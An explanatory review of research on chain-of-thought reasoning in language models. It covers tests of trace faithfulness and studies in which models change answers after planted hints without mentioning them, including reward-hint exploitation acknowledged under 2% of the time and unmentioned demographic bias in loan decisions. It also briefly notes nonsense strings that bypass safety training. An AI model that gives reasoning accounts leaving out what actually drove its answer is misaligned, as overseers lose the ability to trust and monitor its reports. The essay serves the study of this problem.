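Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether chain-of-thought spoils the same tasks for models. They took six tasks on which some form of verbal thinking makes people worse, created many more problems of each type, and had models answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table gives the results for two models of that year. (For the vehicles, a lower number is better.)

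| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings from a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Learning labels for vehicles (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
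| Tilting cups of water | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Choosing an apartment (easiest choices) | 80% | 87% | 72% | 84% |

In the grammar task, each model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. The wrong strings differed from a correct one by a single letter. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to. Most of the models also did worse with reasoning, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. GPT-4o scored 23.1 points lower with reasoning than without it. This is better evidence than the paper's headline drop of 36.3 points, which compares the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o because o1-preview's reasoning could not be switched off.

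In the face task, the model saw a photograph of a person and had to pick out the same person from five other photographs. All the faces fitted the same description of race, gender, age, eye colour and hair, so those features could not tell them apart. All six models did worse with reasoning, though the difference was not significant for one of them.

The vehicle task is the clearest example of reasoning hurting performance. A model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle uniquely. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. People who have to explain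 the labels also tend to look for a rule. With a strongly worded instruction to match the licence plates, the models no longer did worse when they reasoned, so writing out the reasoning was not harmful in itself.

The other three tasks did not show the human pattern. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning helped GPT-4o enormously here, but slightly hurt the two models that did best without it. In the cup task, people have to judge how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in another, and they do better by imagining the movement than by talking it through. For models, reasoning made no significant difference. In the apartment task, people who read dozens of statements about four apartments in quick succession choose worse after deliberating than after a distraction,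 while reasoning mostly helped the models. (Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, since it often failed to give an answer at all.)

Liu and colleagues attribute the split to the different reasons people fail. They expect models to share the failures that arise because faces are hard for anyone to put into words, or because both people and models tend to use language to state simple, general rules. They don't expect models to share failures that come from a person's short memory or lack of training in logic, because a model's training data includes a great deal of logic and all the statements about the apartments remain in its input. And if a model has no experience of movement, it can't lose the advantage people get from imagining a tilting cup.

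This rule is sensible, but it only predicts scores, and the causes of those scores could differ between people and models. When people describe a face and then fail to recognize it, the usual explanation is that the description crowds out their visual memory. The models had the original photograph in their input throughout, so their text could not have crowded it out in the same way, and something in that text must have outweighed the photograph.

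Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answering and chain-of-thought. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, none had a larger average drop in performance than their 50 results. The drops are therefore hard to attribute to chance, though the 50 results come from only six tasks and a few models, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Psychology seems to be a good place to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought hurts performance.

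### Newer models with a switch

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) extends these findings to related tasks in which models pick up a pattern from examples, as in the grammar task. The models were poor at stating the pattern in their reasoning, but their final answers were better than one would expect from the patterns they stated. The proposed explanation is that the answer draws partly on what the model would have said without reasoning, and that the badly stated pattern makes the answer worse.

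Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, took their prediction from Liu and colleagues. People pick up stereotypes partly by absorbing which words go together, much as they absorb an artificial grammar, so if reasoning disrupts that kind of learning, it should also weaken stereotyped associations. Apsel and Jones had models match words like "career" and "family" to names like Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means every match followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

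Reasoning cut the score sharply for Claude and hardly at all for Gemini. The score also fell for OpenAI's models, from 0.413 to 0.130, but that comparison was between two different models. Apsel and Jones then tried words without social content, such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but usually appears alongside bad things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so the drop in the earlier scores, though predicted, probably didn't happen for the predicted reason. It may have more to do with training against social bias, which could have more influence when a model writes before answering.

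Claude and Gemini can run with reasoning on or off, which makes the comparison cleaner because the same network answers both times. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses such switches to examine how models judge sources. It measures how much more a source influences them when it comes with a plausible-looking method than when it is presented minimally. The table shows this effect along with Apsel and Jones's scores.

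| Measure | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Stereotype score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Effect of a plausible method | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Effect of a plausible method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Effect of a plausible method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effect of a plausible method | Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

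Turning reasoning on did not make the model see through a specious source. Specious numbers persuaded it nearly as well as a sound-looking method did, with reasoning on or off.

Reasoning helps a great deal on other tasks. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), turning on reasoning raised scores on business policy decisions by 21.8 percentage points in one answer format. With reasoning on, models specially trained for these decisions scored within a point of models without that training.

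The effect of reasoning can also vary within one test. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped when the model had to work out what someone meant socially, but it could hurt on questions about everyday physics or about what a phrase applies to, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures in models with tools. In some, the model attempted a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never ran the code, which the same set-up ran correctly without reasoning. In others, it concluded that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

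*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The fall is hard to interpret because models may write more when a question is difficult. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence, from questions about what other people believe. Longer reasoning again went with failure, but capping the length reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra text caused some of the failures.

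### Which condition is the normal one

*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, compares a model that answers without writing out its reasoning to a person thinking silently, and a model that writes it out to a person explaining their thoughts aloud. By this comparison, a model with its reasoning switched off would be equivalent to a silent control group. But people in a silent group can still think in as many steps as they like. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models a new word-analogy task with distracting words of similar meaning. The distraction hurt the performance of both and led the people to work through the problem step by step. A model with its reasoning switched off has far fewer passes in which to do this.

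People normally solve problems silently, so researchers can use a silent control group to check whether thinking aloud changes how they do it. A reasoning model writes a trace by default, and saving a copy does not affect the run, so there is no comparable disturbance to check for. Prompting the model to explain itself, however, does change the input. Switching reasoning off changes the computation itself, so it does not provide an equivalent of the silent control.

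Researchers want opposite results from this comparison for people and for models. If people score differently when they think aloud, the transcript may describe a process that talking created. If their scores don't change, a psychologist can be fairly comfortable using the transcripts. If a model scores differently with its reasoning switched off, the text evidently contributed something, which makes it more interesting to study. If the model's score doesn't change, the researcher learns only that it could have solved the problems without the text.

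The silent condition is also harder to set up for a model than for a person. Liu and colleagues had to use another model for part of their comparison, as did Apsel and Jones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that some models go on reasoning even when told to answer directly. An experimenter can hear when a participant in the silent group starts talking, but checking that a model has not reasoned in writing means reading everything it wrote, including the part labelled as the answer.

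Even a clean comparison doesn't show how the text made a difference. It could provide room for more computation, or it could lead the model towards a particular interpretation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish these explanations using the word "some". People who hear that some of the guests left usually take it to mean that not all of them did, but they do so less often when they have to remember something else at the same time. The test would give models a similar memory load, with reasoning on and off. If reasoning provides room for more computation, it should help a model under load keep the "not all" meaning. If the written text leads the model away from that meaning, reasoning should push it towards the literal one, where "some" is compatible with "all".

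## Cutting, corrupting and replacing a model's reasoning text

Researchers test which parts of a model's reasoning text affect its answer by changing a part and checking whether the answer changes. The model will continue from the edited text just as it would from its own. An experimenter can ask people who are thinking aloud to be quiet, but can't make them continue from a thought they never had.

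### Four ways to change a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the procedures that many later studies use. They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight tests. In one question, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chose 7.2%.

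*Truncation* means cutting off the trace after a given sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the model still chooses 7.2% when the trace stops after the first sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to its choice.

To *insert an error*, Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model then continued from there. In the example, 24% became 20%. The model went on to compute 6%, which wasn't among the options, and settled on 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2%, the right answer, is slightly closer.)

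In the *paraphrase* test, a model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the reworded text. If the useful information lay in the exact wording or punctuation rather than the meaning, rewording should lower accuracy.

Finally, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with *filler*, a row of dots up to the length of the longest trace for that question. The dots give the model extra forward passes but no information. If the extra passes alone helped, the dots should help too.

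The table gives results for five of the eight tests. A score in the last two columns is 0 if the change never altered the answer, and higher if it did so more often or later in the trace.

| Test | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Truncation | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
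| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without its trace. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but hardly raised the number of correct ones, so comparing scores with and without reasoning would have missed its effect.

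Paraphrasing the reasoning text barely reduced accuracy, and replacing it with filler did not improve accuracy. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with sums, the answer depended less on the reasoning text when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

Truncation can miss smaller effects, because an answer may become less likely without changing. *LIFT* (2025) therefore measures the drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability when step *i* and everything after it are missing:

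$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the steps. If the answer has a probability of 90% with the full trace and 45% with the shortened one, the score is log 2 (about 0.69), even if the model would give the same answer both times.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the filler test that replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This is a generous use of "faithful", because a changed answer shows that the model depended on the trace, but the trace might still misdescribe what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning a model writes after its answer is settled could happen to be accurate.

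### What a changed answer shows

People who discuss these tests often merge three claims: that the text affects the answer, that its content affects the answer, and that the content means to the model what it means to us.

Suppose a model writes "144, 720" and then answers 864. If deleting both numbers makes the answer wrong, the text affects the answer. But a row of dots might have worked just as well, so the researcher also has to replace the numbers with filler of the same length. If that makes the answer wrong too, the content matters. The numbers could still be in a private code, as in the Catalan program that added ten to everything it wrote. The best evidence that 144 means 144 would be the model answering 874 when the researcher changes 144 to 154.

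Levy and colleagues mark this last distinction by calling what the model writes "reasoning tokens" and using "reasoning text" for the same tokens as a person reads them in English.

Text with no content can help a model, though it didn't help the one that Lanham and colleagues tested. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the transformers could solve problems that they failed when they had to answer immediately, using computation that a reader could not see. They learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. Dots cannot carry an intermediate result from the top layer back to the bottom one, so they suit work that a model can do in parallel, such as checking many triples of numbers.

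In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) find that content matters much more than length for ordinary models. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Matching the plans keeps length from being a proxy for difficulty.

In pairs of reasoning traces on a set of mathematics problems, the longer trace was correct half a percentage point less often for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more often for five models trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of earlier results, while restating and elaborating made no difference. Both traces in every pair contained the working, so this comparison shows only what additional text contributes.

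Wang and Reid also had models rewrite traces in a concise and a wordy version, and replaced the numbers with placeholders so that nothing could be copied. The wordy versions usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points. The benefit grew when every number was removed, and filler of the same length did not help.

The intermediate results in a model's reasoning text can be useful even when they aren't in a form people can read. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes experiments on multiplication and similar problems in which removing everything except numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. The researchers then trained models to store each intermediate number in a single special token that a person cannot read. This worked better than ordinary written steps on five-digit multiplication, but worse on other problems with larger numbers.

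### When the last line gives the answer away

A trace usually ends by stating its answer. Lanham and colleagues therefore never paraphrased a whole trace, because the model could have copied the answer from the reworded ending. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows how much trouble that last line can cause.

Garcia took worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, each ending with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and put errors into the first, middle or last third. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, read each solution and gave an answer. Errors in the first two thirds did no harm, but errors in the last third reduced its accuracy from 97% to 21%. When the answer sentence was removed, errors in the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The larger drop was therefore mostly due to the answer sentence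 and does not show that the decisive reasoning comes at the end.

Garcia also combined correct and incorrect working with correct and incorrect last lines. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Working | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

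Garcia is right that the last line matters most, but the working matters too. When the last line was wrong, correct working raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%.

Larger models were much harder to mislead. Given correct working and a wrong last line, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. Results for the same model could vary between versions of the problems. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time in one version and 59% of the time in another. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be negligible in today's leading models.

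Garcia presents part of this work as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method, but leaves the later steps in place after corrupting an earlier one, so a correct last line can remain. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the error, including the answer. Garcia's criticism therefore applies to studies that corrupt one step and keep the rest, and much less to the original error test.

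The small models also did not settle on an answer first and then write working to justify it. Garcia had two Qwen models write their own solutions to 200 problems, stopped them after each step and asked for the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was right on 2% of the problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three. With the complete solution, it was right on 56%. Of the problems it eventually solved, it had the answer after the first step in fewer than 4%, and the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model was almost the same. (A model might have worked out more than it can answer when interrupted, which takes a look at its internal activations to discover.)

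### Working for the wrong maze

The most surprising evidence about meaning comes from changing the traces a model learns from. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models learned to write a record of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm, before giving the path. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always takes the one with the lowest sum of the steps needed to reach it and its distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Because these rules are exact, a program can check every line of the record, which isn't possible for pages of English.

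For some models, Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. The table shows how many test mazes the models solved. The ordinary mazes had no loops, while the caves had open spaces and loops.

| Training mazes | Training records | Mazes of the same type | Caves carved by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
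| Ordinary | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did as well as the others or much better. So they were not running A\* on the maze when they wrote the record.

The models trained on correct records are harder to interpret. On the ordinary mazes that the model solved, 97.7% of its records were valid. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that this figure would be 100% if correct answers depended on correct records. That standard is strict, because one illegal step invalidates a record thousands of tokens long, and people sometimes get the right answer despite a slip in their working. But on solved mazes that needed longer searches than those in training, only about half of the records were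 valid.

The results with swapped records also do not show that a model trained on correct records ignores their content. Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and the models trained on swapped records may have used them as room for hidden computation, like the transformers trained on dots. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. It is also possible that a model uses the content of its records when most of them are correct, and becomes less accurate when some are not.

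Additional training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, further weakened the link between correct answers and valid records. After this training, the model trained on correct cave records solved 89.1% of caves, up from 56.2%, but the share of solved caves with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reasoning models usually learn from the same kind of reward, so their readable reasoning steps could become less dependable as their answers improve.

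### Whether to call it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), members of the same research group, object to both "thinking" and "reasoning trace" and prefer the neutral "intermediate tokens". They argue that the familiar names lead people to trust wrong answers and researchers to look for meaning that may not exist.

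DeepSeek's developers took the word "aha" as a sign of sudden insight in their R1 model. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no internal state that could change in this way, because the next pass differs only in having one more token to read. That goes too far, because something in the previous pass made "aha" the likely next word. It may have been the detection of an error, though the word alone doesn't show whether it was.

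They propose thinking of the text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to make. If *T* is the task and *PA* the added text, *PA* helps when

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

This condition doesn't require *PA* to make sense to a person. Strings of apparent nonsense can bypass a model's safety training, so unreadable text can influence a model. When DeepSeek's developers trained R1 to write readable English, where an earlier version had mixed English and Chinese, its accuracy fell.

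Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it when they saw the model's trace or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right. This is a reason to verify answers rather than judge them by their traces, even for someone who thinks that traces are usually informative.

Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that the text improves answers and that people may sometimes interpret it correctly, but deny that anyone can rely on those interpretations. They also exempt research on how the text helps the model, citing *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, as an example.

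To measure how much a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model just before it, had the model write something else and continue to an answer, and repeated this many times to see how the final answers changed. This disrupts the reasoning less than inserting an error does, because the replacement is text the model might well have written anyway. A few sentences mattered far more than the rest, and many of them set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea.

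One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first digit begins with a zero in binary, which doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model changed course after a sentence in its trace proposed converting the number to decimal to check. Levy and colleagues had wondered whether a remark about changing course affects what a model does next. Here it did, since the model made the conversion and dropped its first answer.

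Such a result shows that a particular sentence matters, but it does not by itself show that the model uses the sentence as we understand it. The evidence is stronger when researchers can predict *how* an edit will change the answer. When they changed 24% of the Huhulians to 20%, the model arrived at 6%, as the altered sentence implies. If the reasoning text were a private code, it would have to agree with ordinary arithmetic in every such test and survive paraphrase. Pan and colleagues also describe attention heads (parts of a model's attention mechanism) that pick out results the model has already written and carry them forward.

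Models trained from scratch on mazes have never read ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about traces in English, though Valmeekam and colleagues found a largely similar pattern when they further trained an existing language model. These experiments show that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. The edits to calculations suggest that the numbers in them often do carry their apparent meaning.

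Removing one sentence at a time can underestimate the importance of information that a trace repeats. If the partial product 144 appears twice, removing either copy may change nothing, and a researcher would conclude that the model needed neither, even if it needed one of them.

### Repeating a word during mental arithmetic

The nearest human counterpart to these tests is *articulatory suppression*, in which people repeat a word such as "the" while working on a task. The repetition occupies the speech system, so it is hard for them to say anything else to themselves. A silent control group can't show what inner speech contributes, because its members can still talk in their heads.

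In 1994 Robert Logie, Kenneth Gilhooly and Valerie Wynn had people add series of two-digit numbers mentally. Articulatory suppression made them less accurate, but producing letters in random order, which demands much more attention, reduced their accuracy considerably more. Ansgar Fürst and Graham Hitch found in 2000 that suppression disrupted the addition of longer numbers when people saw the numbers only briefly, but had no effect when the numbers stayed in view. This suggests that people used inner speech mainly to keep the numbers in mind, and could do the adding without it.

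Articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word such as "the" while doing a task, can show whether the task depends on inner speech. It can't show which words mattered, because the experimenter can't change an inner "one forty four" to "one fifty four" and see what answer follows. Replacing a model's reasoning with a row of dots also swaps meaningful text for meaningless text, but the dots give the model additional passes in which to compute, while repeating a word takes some of the person's attention away from the task. Researchers therefore often compare suppression with another simple activity, such as tapping, to separate the effect of losing inner speech from the effect of doing two things at once.

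## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

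Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. But they think people often explain a choice by picking a plausible cause rather than by remembering how they chose, and a stocking's position is not a plausible cause of its quality.

Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly asked for information that was never in short-term memory. A why-question also invites people to make up an answer without remembering anything. And in experiments that compare groups, participants can't say from memory why they behaved differently from the other group, because they never made that comparison. The same is true of the stocking study, where each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, and the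 position effect only shows up across many shoppers.

Ericsson and Simon also object that the questions usually came too late, but this objection is weaker here because the interviewers asked as soon as people had chosen. They concede that the studies provide little data on what participants attended to, so their reply is partly conjecture.

The two sides disagree less about position than it seems. Ericsson and Simon would also have expected shoppers who thought aloud while comparing the stockings to leave out position if they had paid no attention to it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. For instance, a shopper who says that the last pair felt softer might be right about how it felt without knowing why.

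### Planting a hint

Unlike a human participant, a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first time. Researchers therefore ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it.

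Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the hint changes 50 of its answers to the hinted option. If 20 of those 50 traces mention the professor, the rate of mention is 40%. The other 30 traces justify the hinted option some other way, and the researchers count them as unfaithful by omission.

Some of the 50 answers might have changed without the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, notes that a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. If 5 of the 50 changes were due to chance, only 45 were due to the hint. The true rate would then be between 33% and 44%, depending on whether the traces for those 5 answers mention the professor.

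Nisbett and Wilson had faced the same difficulty in an experiment on word associations. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%, so about half the students who gave these answers would have given them anyway. Nisbett and Wilson therefore divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had really influenced. This ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words, which means that for some words many more students reported an influence than could have experienced one.

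Researchers look for mentions of a hint only where the hint changed the model's answer, so the mention rate cannot exceed 100%. The rate misses the opposite error, in which a chain-of-thought attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference.

### How often models mention the hint

In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a bias much like the stocking shoppers'. They showed models solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. For *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), researchers read 1,040 biased answers from GPT-3.5-generation models and found that the reasoning never mentioned most kinds of bias. Even when the prompt openly suggested an answer, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggestion only 4% of the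 time.

Reasoning models acknowledge hints more often. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

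Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 498 questions and similar hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted little about its rate. The table shows the results by type of hint, counted in two ways.

| Hint | Claim in the prompt | Changed answers | Acknowledged (keywords first) | Acknowledged (judge only) |
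|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag marked "answer key" contains it | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

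The keyword count includes any trace that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", and a panel of models checks only the remaining traces. For the last column, a single model judged whether each trace *relied* on the hint. The two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the professor hint. If a model mentions the professor, says it will work the problem out independently and then reaches the professor's answer, its trace could be counted by the first method but not the second. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

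The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, was the most like the stockings. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these counts because it added no text that could be mentioned in a trace.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the tests. These percentages therefore can't be treated as fixed properties of a model.

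The hints in these tests all point to wrong answers, and models may be even less likely to mention helpful hints in their traces. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less about the hints. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. The count doesn't show what Young calls suppression, because an answer that summarises the reasoning leaves out most of the trace and might leave out the hint for the same reason. The final answer is a closer counterpart than the trace to what the shoppers said, because they also spoke after choosing.

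### Without a planted hint

A test with planted hints could exaggerate the problem, since users rarely tell a chatbot that they have gained unauthorized access to the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore used ordinary questions in reversed pairs. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. The reasoning in the published example was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time, the reasoning in the example was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

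Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model didn't apply the same standard to both questions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one question than on the other, and its errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. They found this in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

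These figures look far better than the hint results partly because they are shares of all pairs, including the many in which nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer, whereas the hint rates include only cases in which something did. The criteria are also strict. But reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and then the trace could be an accurate record of poor recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning inside the model before it began to write.

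In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned factors in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model suggested factors that might matter and, for each factor, edited the applications to make two versions that differed only in that factor. Seven other models then decided on both versions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed between the two versions, it cited religion 12.4% of the time.

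An effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged, and even a careful reader of a single trace would find nothing wrong with it. The bias is visible only in a comparison of many pairs of applications. Ericsson and Simon's point about group comparisons also applies to the model, because a run with only one version of an application gives the model nothing to compare it with.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the researchers still counted as a mention. If the background did affect the decision, the trace contains a false statement rather than an omission.

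### What a model attends to

On Ericsson and Simon's account, the shoppers didn't mention position because it presumably never reached their short-term memory. For this explanation to apply to models, a model must have something that works like short-term memory.

The model's input is a poor candidate. The sentence about the professor stays in the input throughout, and every later pass can use it. If being in the input counted as being attended to, the model would attend to everything, and the theory could not explain why a trace mentions some things and leaves out others. (The shoppers could see where the stockings were, too. Being able to see something is not the same as attending to it.)

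A model's attention mechanism works quite differently from human attention. Its attention heads aren't limited to a handful of items, and they can draw on information the model isn't writing about. For example, a head could pick up an applicant's religion while the model writes about debts.

The trace contains only a few of the things that might have affected the answer, which makes it look more like short-term memory. But it would be circular to say that a model omits the hint because it attends only to what it writes.

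The internal state through which such a hint changes the answer has yet to be identified. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a compact place in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through which an expert's endorsement acts on the answer. They copied internal activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards its original answer. They ran seven such tests and found no place that mattered more when the endorsement had changed the answer than when it had not. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may have missed it. About 73% of the traces they examined mentioned the expert, but as Li and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the mention reflects how the endorsement worked.

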